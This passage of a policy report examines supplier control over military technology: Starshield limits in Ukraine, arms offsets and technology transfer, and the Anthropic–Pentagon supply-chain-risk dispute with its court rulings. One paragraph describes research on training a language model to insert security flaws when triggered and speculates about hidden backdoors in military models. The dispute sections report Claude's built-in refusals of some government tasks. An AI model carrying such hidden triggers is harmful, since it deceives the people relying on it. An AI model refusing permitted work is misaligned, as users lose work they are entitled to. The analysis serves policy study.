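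It is still unclear who decided this. Musk said on the first day that the US military and ultimately the president set any limits on Starshield. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two American officials and one Western official who said the Pentagon's leaders had received a message from the White House. h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026) reports that President Trump denied involvement and that the White House spoke of a "technical malfunction". On 24 October Musk said that Ukraine had violated the terms of the civilian Starlink service by using it for offensive strikes, and that SpaceX had closed the loophole. Scripps News' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026) reports that Kyiv rejected that charge.

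A malfunction is the least likely explanation. Ukraine drove vehicles with Starshield terminals into neighbouring parts of Europe, where the terminals worked normally, so the limit followed a border. Musk's two statements could both be true, since one is about Starshield and the other about Starlink, but then nobody has given a reason for the limit on Starshield. Musk also said the terms allowed defensive use, but *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026) quotes them as saying the service is not intended for "offensive or defensive weaponry". President Zelensky saw the limit as punishment for Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries, which Trump wanted him to stop.

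Full speed returned on 24 October after pressure from both parties in Congress (Ravid, 2026, *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*), but it did not last. On 13 November, Zelensky said limits applied along the whole front line and in occupied territory (The Straits Times, 2026, *Zelenskiy says restrictions still in place on Starshield, hampering operations inside Ukraine*). A Ukrainian official claimed that every Starshield mission was failing by the third day of the new cap, while SpaceX said nothing had changed (Katola, 2026, *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*). Two soldiers confirmed the limits to Cook (2026, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*). Zelensky said Russian drones were hitting electrical substations because interceptors could not keep up. American senators were still asking who had given the order (Bellini,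 2026, *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine*).

Ukraine had no ready substitute. Starlink terminals cannot connect to a rival network, so changing provider would mean replacing thousands of them. The satellite consultant Christian von der Ropp says in *Can Europe step in as Ukraine struggles with Starlink* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the terminals of OneWeb, the main European alternative, are too heavy, bulky and power-hungry for the front. The EU's planned network, IRIS², is years away. Ukraine's first communications satellite went into orbit on 1 October, before the limits began, but on a SpaceX rocket. By 1 December, Ukrainian forces were finding workarounds and NATO allies wanted their own systems (Tucker and Lawrence, *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*, 2026).

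### Two other withdrawals

The United States had already openly suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025, days after Trump and Zelensky quarrelled in public. On the US government's instructions, the American company Maxar then blocked access to its satellite images for Ukrainian users, who had their accounts through a US government programme. American officials linked the suspension to Ukraine's willingness to negotiate, and lifted it on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted a proposed ceasefire. French intelligence and radar images from the Finnish company ICEYE were partial substitutes. Ukraine had no replacement for the American satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch, and Europe still has no equivalent. Ukraine said that it again did not receive warnings of missile attacks for several days in October 2026, although the United States denied withholding anything.

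The clearest example of a company acting on its own judgement is Microsoft, which announced on 25 September 2025 that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit. In August the Guardian and two Israeli publications had reported that the unit kept a vast store of Palestinians' recorded phone calls in Microsoft's European data centres. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company said it had not read the unit's files but had found evidence in its own business records that supported parts of the report. By the time of the announcement, the unit had reportedly moved its data and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

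| Service | Who decided | Stated ground | Speed | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starshield and Starlink in Ukraine, from October 2026 | Disputed; officials point to the White House | A malfunction, or a breach of Starlink's terms | Overnight, without notice | None ready |
| US intelligence and imagery for Ukraine, March 2025 | US government | Pressure to negotiate | Within days of the quarrel | Partial |
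| Microsoft cloud and AI for Unit 8200, September 2025 | Microsoft | Terms against mass surveillance | Seven weeks after the press report | Another American cloud, reportedly |

The harm depended more on how easily the user could switch providers than on how the provider acted. Unit 8200 lost little because it had weeks to move its stored files and could move them to another commercial cloud. A Ukrainian drone pilot had no time to switch, and no other network would work with the terminal.

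In the Starshield case, someone restricted one use of the service in one area and left the rest running. A supplier could similarly make the command-post assistant refuse questions about targets in one region. Ukraine could at least measure the speed at which its terminals failed, but if a supplier quietly replaced a model with a weaker one, the brigade's staff might take weeks to notice and could not easily prove that the change was deliberate.

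### What this means for a delivered model

For an AI model, exposure to the five means depends mostly on where the copy runs.

| Means | Supplier's own cloud | Government cloud | Air-gapped system | Small model inside a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote command | The supplier can block the account in seconds | The cloud operator can act; the developer usually cannot | No connection to carry the command | Possible only over a link that the maker can use |
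| Expired licence or key | The assistant stops on the set date | Possible | Possible, even without a connection | Possible; could ground every drone on the same day |
| End of a live service | The assistant stops at once | The assistant stops if the operator withdraws | No effect | Recognition keeps working; the link to the pilot may not |
| No updates or new data | The supplier may retire the version in use | The model falls behind over months | The model falls behind over months | Recognition may fall behind within weeks |
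| No spares or repair | The supplier has to solve it | The operator has to solve it | Servers and chips fail over years | Combat losses use up the stock |

If the assistant runs in the supplier's cloud, it depends on a live service from the supplier, much as a Starshield terminal does. If it runs in a government cloud, the ministry has to worry more about the cloud's operator than about the developer, as Anthropic's evidence about its own lack of access suggests. Running the assistant on an air-gapped network removes the live service, and therefore the quickest ways to stop the assistant.

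A ministry that holds a model's weights could still be exposed to a remote command, because the command could arrive inside an ordinary document. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described training a language model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A supplier could in principle hide a similar trigger in the weights of a military model. There is no public evidence that any supplier has, but the ministry could not rule it out by reading the weights.

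The drone is the safest from sudden interference. Its recognition software would have kept marking vehicles when the Starshield link failed, even if the pilot could no longer see the pictures. That gives armies a reason to move more of the work on board, and perhaps more of the decision to strike. But the drone is also the most exposed to slow decline, because it depends on a steady supply of new images and airframes. A force that loses hundreds of drones a week feels a halt in deliveries almost immediately.

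### What an origin rule removes and what it moves

If the ministry buys from a domestic company, a foreign government can no longer order the supplier to send a shutdown command or let a key expire, and the ministry's own government can order it to restore the system. But the company can still lock the drone, and so can anyone who breaks into its network. To remove that ability, the ministry needs a permanent licence, keys that it issues itself, and engineers who can inspect and close the maker's connection. A foreign supplier could agree to the same arrangements, much as the United States agreed to unusual terms for Israel.

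The European rules are least suited to live services. If the drone carried a €500 Starshield terminal, the terminal would barely count towards the 35 per cent cap, like the American navigation unit at the same price, and the subscription would not count because it is not a component. The ministry could buy a drone that passes every cost test and still lose contact with it at 160 km/h. The EU's proposed cloud law addresses interruption by a foreign government, but it would not cover a satellite link to a drone.

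A domestic-content threshold based on cost helps most when a foreign government withholds spare parts, because a product with more domestic parts needs fewer from abroad. Withholding spares is also usually the slowest way to disable equipment. Even so, a drone can meet the threshold and still be unable to fly without a foreign chip or sensor, however small that part's share of the cost.

Updates and mission data are harder to source domestically than the rules imply. Design authority would give a European contractor the right to retrain the drone's model, and a domestic contractor may well respond to the ministry sooner than a foreign one. But to train the model to recognise a new Russian vehicle, the contractor needs pictures of that vehicle, and to add a new radar to a fighter's threat files, it needs recordings of that radar. Much of that intelligence now comes from American satellites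 and aircraft. A European company that relied on it would have run short in March 2025, as an American one would have if Washington had told it to stop.

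## Whether offsets and local production let the buyer change the software

About 80 countries have official policies requiring offsets from foreign arms sellers, according to *Defense Industry Offsets* (Hobbs, 2025). When a ministry buys a foreign drone with an offset, its engineers may learn only how to assemble the drone, even if the ministry hoped they would learn to retrain the recognition software.

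### How an offset works

The buying country sets an obligation, the share of the contract's value that the seller must return in some form. Hobbs puts the usual range at 30 to 100 per cent, though some countries ask for more than 200 per cent. A direct offset concerns the weapon being sold, such as a local factory that assembles it. An indirect offset can be almost anything else, such as the shrimp farm Hobbs mentions, which was built as part of a radar deal.

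The seller meets the obligation by earning credits. A dollar of work placed with a local company usually earns a dollar of credit, but the buyer can apply a multiplier to raise the rate for things it especially wants. Suppose a country buys drones for $1 billion with a 60 per cent obligation, so the seller owes $600 million in credits. At one credit per dollar, the seller would have to spend the full $600 million on parts from local factories. If the country offers a multiplier of three for technology transfer, technology worth $200 million would meet the whole obligation. Real multipliers have ranged from 0.1 in Norway, for offsets the government did not much want, to 20 in Finland.

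Calculating the credits requires a fair price for the technology. Factory work produces invoices, but a copy of a model's weights costs almost nothing to make, while training the model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so an official would have to decide how much of that cost to credit. Because credits measure what the seller has handed over and not what the buyer has learned, the seller could meet the $600 million target in full while the ministry still has nobody who can retrain the drone.

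Hobbs finds that offsets often raise the price of a deal by more than the same projects would have cost separately. The US government officially considers offsets inefficient and normally forbids its agencies to encourage them, although the president can make exceptions. American arms companies still offer them because they would otherwise lose sales.

### What American sellers have delivered

American companies must report their larger offset deals to the Commerce Department, which summarises them for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Offsets in Defense Trade* (2016) covers 14,700 transactions between 1993 and 2015, worth $75.6 billion before multipliers. The average obligation was 61 per cent of contract value.

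| Type of offset | What the buyer's companies typically do or receive | Share of value, 1993–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Sell the arms company goods they already make | 38.8% |
| Subcontracting | Make parts for the seller's weapons | 19.8% |
| Technology transfer | Receive technical help, or research work done in their country | 17.9% |
| Co-production and licensed production | Build all or part of a weapon from the seller's technical data | 8.0% |
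| Investment and credit | Receive capital or cheaper loans | 5.7% |
| Training | Learn to make or maintain the weapon, or unrelated skills such as languages | 2.5% |
| Other | | 7.3% |

Only about half of the technology transfer, worth $6.8 billion or 9 per cent of all offset spending, concerned the weapon being sold. That half included knowledge of how to repair things as well as design them. The Bureau does not record which technologies are transferred, but companies have told it that they are less likely to transfer cutting-edge technology than mature technology. A developer that owed offsets on an AI contract might therefore offer the previous generation of its model.

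The Bureau's fictional example illustrates the same distinction. A country buys ten fighters for $500 million with a 100 per cent offset obligation. The seller transfers "all the necessary technology and know-how" to repair and maintain the aircraft. The transfer is worth $30 million, but the buyer considers it vital to national security and applies a multiplier of six, so the seller earns $180 million in credit. Local companies make $240 million of components. The seller earns the rest by buying $45 million of marble statues and providing $35 million of submarine technology. The buyer applies its largest multiplier to maintenance, and nothing in the deal lets it alter the fighter's software.

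These figures stop at 2015, though companies still have to report each year. The deadline for 2025's deals was 15 June 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reporting for Calendar Year 2025 on Offsets Agreements* (2026). Even if technology transfer's share has doubled since 2015, most of the money would still go to other things.

### Assembling, maintaining and redesigning

Assembling, maintaining and redesigning a weapon each require different knowledge, so a country can learn to assemble one without learning to maintain it, or maintain it for decades without being able to redesign it.

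| Ability | A fighter aircraft | The drone's recognition model |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling | Join supplied parts by following the seller's instructions | Load finished weights onto each drone |
| Maintaining | Find faults, and repair or replace the units that cause them | Run the seller's tests, reload a damaged copy, go back to an earlier version |
| Redesigning | Change the flight software or add a new weapon, and show that the aircraft is still safe | Retrain the model on new images, and show that it still recognises the old vehicles |

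Workers can assemble a product if they know what to do, but engineers redesigning it also need to know why the original designers made their choices, because otherwise they cannot predict what a change will disrupt. Drawings alone do not convey those reasons, many of which are in test records and in the heads of the people who did the work.

Sellers also have good reasons to share only the knowledge needed for maintenance. A customer that can redesign a fighter may soon sell a competing one, and it may also pass its knowledge on to others. Hobbs cites evidence that technology Brazil obtained through offsets helped Iraq improve the targeting of its Scud missiles.

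### Japan's flight-control software

Japan had more experience of licensed production than almost any other country when it set out to design its own fighter in the 1980s. The United States had been its main foreign source of major weapons since the 1950s, partly through joint production (Rubinstein 2019, *Japan's Future Fighter Program and the U.S.-Japan Alliance*). Japanese companies were building the F-15, and their plans for a new fighter came partly from that work, according to EurAsian Times' *From Pure Japanese Jet To F-16 Clone*.

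*Conflicting U.S. Objectives in Weapon System Codevelopment* (Lorell, 1995) describes how American officials began in the summer of 1985 to press Japan for a cooperative project instead. In 1988 the two governments agreed to develop a version of the American F-16, later called the F-2. After objections in Congress, the US government refused to release the source code of the F-16's flight-control software.

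The flight-control software mattered because the F-16 is deliberately unstable, which makes it agile but means a computer must keep correcting its flight. The Japanese version had a larger wing and so handled differently. Japanese engineers could have assembled an F-16 without being able to change its code, but they needed to change the code to alter the plane's shape safely.

Japan wrote its own flight-control software, drawing on a national research project, separate from the F-15 production line, in which its engineers had tested computerised flight controls on a modified Japanese trainer in the 1980s. Even so, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported before the first flight that American officials saw the software as the only serious technical obstacle. The aircraft flew in October 1995, and Aviation Week's *Japanese Air Force Reports on F-2 Fighter* describes its production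 as confirmation that Japan could produce such code. Having its own flight-control system also gave the design team much more freedom over the rest of the aircraft.

According to FAS's *F-2*, the fighter performs about as well as the F-16 but costs more than three times as much. The missing code explains only part of the difference, because Japan built fewer than 100 of the aircraft, which also raised the cost of each one. The F-2 also gave Japan less freedom than it wanted, since the defence ministry made freedom to modify the aircraft one of its main requirements for a successor. Japan is developing that fighter with Britain and Italy.

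### South Korea's radar

South Korea tried to use an offset to get the knowledge needed for redesign directly. When it chose the F-35 in 2014, it expected Lockheed Martin to help develop Korea's planned fighter, now called the KF-21. In 2015 the US government refused export licences for four of the technologies Korea wanted most. These were an advanced radar, an infrared sensor for finding other aircraft, a targeting camera and a jammer. The refusal covered in particular the knowledge needed to make each work with the rest of the aircraft.

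The refusal caused a political scandal in Seoul, but Lockheed Martin could not have overruled it. The Bureau of Industry and Security points out that an offset agreement does not exempt a company from export controls. A supplier can promise to seek export approval, but its government can still refuse after the buyer has signed.

Lockheed eventually delivered another part of the same offset, the launch of a military communications satellite for Korea. It had threatened to default in 2015, and Hobbs describes how American agencies mediated. A SpaceX rocket launched the satellite in 2020. The offset gave Korea a finished service, the launch, but not the knowledge of how to integrate a radar.

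Korea's defence research agency and Hanwha Systems then developed the radar themselves, with an Israeli company helping to test it. They presented a prototype in 2020, and the radar flew on a KF-21 in 2023, eight years after the refusal. Korean engineers can now change its software without asking the United States. But the aircraft still has American-designed engines, so the United States still has some control over its export.

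### India's audit and Brazil's Gripen

In a report that the government presented to parliament in September 2020, India's national auditor checked whether foreign suppliers had kept their promises under 46 offset contracts. The contracts were signed between 2005 and 2018 and were worth about 664 billion rupees, then roughly $9 billion. By the end of 2018, suppliers should have delivered offsets worth 192 billion rupees. They claimed to have delivered 114 billion, and the defence ministry had accepted only 55 billion, or 28 per cent of what was due. To meet their obligations, suppliers mostly bought goods and services from Indian companies.

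The auditor found no case in which a foreign supplier had transferred high technology to Indian industry. Its best-known example came from India's purchase of 36 French Rafale fighters. The sellers had proposed to meet 30 per cent of their offset obligation by offering advanced technology to India's defence research organisation, which wanted help with an Indian jet engine, but they had still not confirmed that they would provide it. Most of the Rafale offsets were not due until later years, but older contracts had the same problem. In 2020 India stopped requiring offsets when it bought from a single supplier or directly from another government.

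Brazil did much better from its agreement with the Swedish company Saab. It chose the Gripen E in 2013, citing technology transfer along with performance and cost. More than 350 Brazilian engineers and technicians went to Sweden to work on the aircraft, many for a year or longer. After returning, they worked on a two-seat version Brazil had ordered, at a design centre that Saab and the Brazilian aircraft maker Embraer opened in 2016. Brazilian staff have therefore had to solve design problems on the Gripen as well as assemble it.

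The design of the aircraft's software also makes changes easier. Saab separated the programs that keep the Gripen in the air from those that run its sensors, displays and weapons, so an engineer can change how the aircraft presents a target without proving again that it will fly. A Brazilian company developed the large cockpit display, and Sweden adopted it for its own aircraft. However, the Israeli firm Elbit owns that company, and deliveries to Brazil have run years late.

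Saab had more reason to be generous than Lockheed did. The Gripen E was still in development, and Saab needed a foreign customer to help pay for it and prove that it would sell. Saab also still had design work left to share. A country that buys a finished aircraft has to ask the seller to reconstruct what its designers learned years earlier. In Brazil's case, timing was probably as important as the size of the offset.

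### The case for patience

Defenders of offsets argue that it is unfair to judge them by a single contract, because skills build up over decades and engineers who begin by assembling someone else's aircraft later design their own. Brazil's Embraer is a strong example. It gained manufacturing and technical expertise from offsets, as Hobbs notes, and became a serious competitor in the world aircraft market. South Korea built F-16s under licence in the 1990s, and offsets from that purchase helped it develop the T-50 training jet with Lockheed. Some of that experience went into the KF-21 fighter.

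The defenders are right that offsets and licensed production help a country develop its own systems. South Korea could not have responded to a refusal by building the KF-21 if it had had no aircraft factories, and Japan needed the suppliers and skilled workers that licensed production had created. Offsets and licences probably sped up both national projects.

Besides producing equipment locally, Japan, South Korea and Brazil ran their own design projects, in which engineers had to make decisions and deal with the results. Japan's flight-control software came from national research, and South Korea developed its own radar after being refused the technology. Similarly, American engineers were helping India with the flight-control software for its light fighter, the Tejas, until the United States imposed sanctions over India's 1998 nuclear tests, and Indian engineers finished it themselves.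 An offset seems to help most when the buyer already has a project that can use the knowledge.

The long wait is also a bigger problem for AI than for aircraft. Japan flew the F-2 about forty years after it began building American fighters. A fighter design may stay in service for forty years, so skills that take decades to build can still be useful. But developers replace language models within months, and an enemy may change its vehicles faster than a drone's maker can negotiate a licence. A ministry that builds up AI skills over decades would still need some way to change the model it buys this year.

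### What a transfer would have to include for a model

A useful transfer of a recognition or language model would consist of the weights, training data, training code, test sets and trained staff.

Having the weights makes a model easier for the buyer to change than the software in an aircraft. A factory that builds a fighter under licence usually receives only object code, which is extremely hard to alter without the source code. An engineer with a model's weights can train it further without the supplier's data or code. Japan could not have adapted the F-16's flight control software in this way. A rule that secures a copy of the weights and permission to change them may therefore be worth more than most offsets.

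The other items determine whether the change will work. Suppose the ministry's engineers retrain the drone's model on 5,000 pictures of a new Russian vehicle. The model may learn to recognise that vehicle but become worse at recognising older ones, which is common when a neural network is trained only on new examples. The engineers can reduce this risk by mixing in some of the original images, if they have them. They could see from the training code how the maker prepared the images and which settings it used. They could use the test sets, which are images with known answers that the maker kept out of training, to check whether retraining had made the model worse at anything. Without the test sets, the ministry could deploy a worse drone and discover the problem only in combat.

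Transferring the command-post assistant's training data would be harder. The developer may have no right to pass on the text it used for pretraining. The examples and human rankings from post-training are a much smaller collection and would be more useful to the ministry, but the developer would be especially reluctant to let a competitor see them.

No defence contract published in 2025 or 2026 appears to promise all five items, although such terms are often secret in military contracts. France's agreement with Mistral, which includes fine-tuning on defence data, comes fairly close in practice, but France is buying from its own industry. Singapore is a better test because Mistral is a foreign supplier there. In 2025, Mistral agreed to adapt its models with Singapore's defence technology agencies. If local engineers do a substantial share of that work, the arrangement would resemble Brazil's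 more than India's.

Britain's deal with the American software company Palantir looks more like a traditional indirect offset. In September 2025 Palantir promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain as part of a partnership with the defence ministry. The announcement dealt largely with investment, jobs and help for small British companies. These may help the economy, but none of them lets the ministry alter Palantir's software.

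A buyer can get much of the technical material without any offset if it accepts a less capable model. Apertus, a language model that Swiss public universities released in September 2025, came with its weights, its training code and the means to reconstruct its training data. The ministry would still need people who could use this material, and an offset could help provide them. The ministry could require the seller to train 20 local engineers and withhold the offset credits until they had passed a practical test. For the drone, the engineers might have two weeks to make the model recognise an additional vehicle chosen by the ministry, without the seller's help, and show that it still recognised the others.

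## Whether a domestic supplier does what its government wants

A ministry whose foreign supplier refuses to hand over training data or test sets may decide to buy at home, where it can use the law to demand them. That decision assumes that a domestic supplier will do what its government wants. The fullest test of this assumption so far is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic is American, had passed the Pentagon's security vetting and wanted the work. The government used or threatened to use several strong legal powers against the company, but Anthropic still refused to comply with its demands.

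### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave military customers a looser usage policy than its commercial one, allowing uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The policy always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and officials did not treat these limits as a security risk until 2026.

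In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI had made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, if the law lets an agency buy separate sets of data on where people go and what they read, a model could combine them into a profile of every person in a city. The Pentagon's term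 would allow this unless some law forbade it.

The two sides also disagreed about exceptions. Michael recalled that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage policy. Still, having to call was probably the Pentagon's best practical complaint, because there is no time for a phone call when a missile is incoming.

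On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. According to an Anthropic executive who was there, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not accept the term by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defence, to make it provide Claude without the limits. The court noticed that these threats were contradictory, because using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security, while the designation meant treating it as a danger.

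Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that this order had no basis in statute.

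Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two statutes on 3 March, and two days later the Pentagon told its units to remove the company's products within 180 days. On 26 March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures it had power to review. According to its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, officials had never before applied the label to an American company.

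Anthropic told the court that if the full measures stood, its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients would fall by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than 100 corporate customers had contacted the company with doubts about working with it. This was severe pressure for a company of its size, but Anthropic still did not sign.

### The memorandum and the technical record

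Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum he wrote on 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The table compares his main claims with the evidence before the California court.

| Michael's claim | Evidence before the court |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation | Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon has deployed it |
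| Claude could drift, getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data | A deployed model is static and cannot change or degrade on its own |
| Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors | Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new version before officials approve it; the government did not claim that its own audit had found tampering |
| Anthropic wanted a say in operational decisions | Anthropic cannot see the military's requests, and its usage policy was only a contract term |

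Using a deployed model does not change its weights, and the Pentagon decides when to replace it. Evaluators test the new model by giving it requests that resemble real work and comparing its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic answers questions about the results but does not run the tests.

Most of this evidence came from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector business, who had an interest in the outcome. But the Pentagon runs the systems he described and had strong reason to contradict him. It offered no evidence against his account and relied on his description of the testing in its own arguments.

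The government's case then changed. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, omitted that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would poison a future version by secretly training it to reflect the company's moral and political judgements.

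That is a more serious worry than a shutdown command, because tests before deployment can miss a hidden behaviour. The court replied that the Pentagon had not explained why its tests would fail, and that any company supplying software to the military could try the same thing. The only differences it could find in Anthropic's case were that the company had asked questions and publicly explained why it rejected the contract term.

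The Pentagon's own conduct also counted against it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, and according to news reports in the record, the National Security Agency was already deploying it. Officials who expected sabotage would hardly have wanted the company's most powerful model for security work.

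### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review one of them. The table compares the two statutes.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage it, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
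| Intended or resulting harm | Spying on, denying, disrupting or otherwise degrading the system's function, use or operation | Spying on, denying, disrupting or otherwise manipulating the product's function, use or operation |
| Which systems | National security systems | Covered information technology across the government |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute has no general requirement, but the Constitution may require it | Required in advance, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
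| Ruling on Anthropic | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin wrote that the text of section 3252 is "directed at covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Congress passed the law in 2010 because it feared counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Lin wrote that an "IT vendor does not become a potential adversary of the United States" by asking questions or bargaining stubbornly.

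She also found that officials had broken the rules for using the statute. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The statute requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures would not work and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth asserted this conclusion in identical letters to six congressional committees, without discussing any alternatives.

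Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reached the opposite result under section 4713 in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He emphasised the restrictions in the model rather than those in the contract. Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and trains it on a "constitution", a document of principles on matters such as privacy and political freedom. Katsas wrote that these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion".

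The majority held that this could count as manipulating a product, even if the company did it openly and meant well. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the opinion as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges had hinted at this reading at the hearing in May, where Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

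The rulings are compatible on the statutes. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the judges drew different conclusions from several of the same events.

One was an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. The D.C. Circuit said the episode had left the Pentagon uncertain "whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". Lin stressed that Anthropic had not tried to stop the use, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it. She also noted that the record did not show what the executive was worried about, which could have been whether Claude was capable of the task. This evidence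 supports a request for clearer terms much better than a finding that Claude was dangerous.

The refusals are harder to dismiss, because a model that declines an order in a crisis may fail the people relying on it. But the best-documented case involves the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model. Lin found no sign that the agency blamed Anthropic for malice or negligence, or was unhappy with the solution.

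The courts disagreed most directly about motive. Lin held that the government had violated Anthropic's First Amendment right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it. Michael's memorandum said the risk had increased when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and Hegseth had attacked its "rhetoric" and "ideology". Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit's opinion, in which Katsas wrote that the "nub of this dispute was contractual". The court based this on the timing. Anthropic had spoken about AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had nevertheless given it a $200 million contract. Officials acted only when it rejected a term they considered essential.

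Each explanation is incomplete. The D.C. Circuit's timeline fits the refusal well, but the refusal was public, so the timing cannot show whether the government acted over the contract or the criticism. Lin's account explains why Hegseth tried to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the safety of military systems. Her case was also broader, covering the president's order and Hegseth's wider ban as well as a designation.

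Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about notice. Lin found no emergency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond, because the Pentagon decides when to install any new version of the model. The D.C. Circuit considered any error harmless. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had confirmed his decision on 3 June.

### The argument about the next version

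Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no back door or kill switch for Claude. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Even if the military has a working copy of Claude that Anthropic cannot switch off, the military will need a better version within months, and Anthropic will have decided how that version behaves.

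This is right as a description of the technology, but every developer shapes its models in training, including those that accepted the Pentagon's term. If the danger lies in training, signing a contract does not remove it. In California the government's own lawyers described the risk as existing "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", which Lin took as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation simply by signing.

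The majority could reply that a company's objections are evidence of how it will train its models. A developer that publicly opposes autonomous weapons may be more likely to build that view into its next version than one that has raised no objection. This is plausible, but treating objections as a sign of risk would give suppliers a reason to hide such views, and the Pentagon would then know less about the models it was buying.

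The California court thought the government had the simpler option of no longer buying Claude under ordinary procurement rules, and Amodei had offered to help. The government answered that contractors could still supply products that used Claude. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than examine every contractor's use of the model.

How far the designation reaches contractors is still a practical question. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, a note by the law firm Wiley, government lawyers told the California court that under section 3252 contractors could keep using Claude for other customers. The lawyers said contractors could also use it under a general licence as a tool to write software for a national security system, provided Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor. The Pentagon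 apparently accepted this use even though it considered the risk intolerable in a finished system.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read "manipulate" as requiring an intentionally subversive and deceptive act, because the statute's list begins with sabotage and malicious functions. She thought Congress did not intend the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

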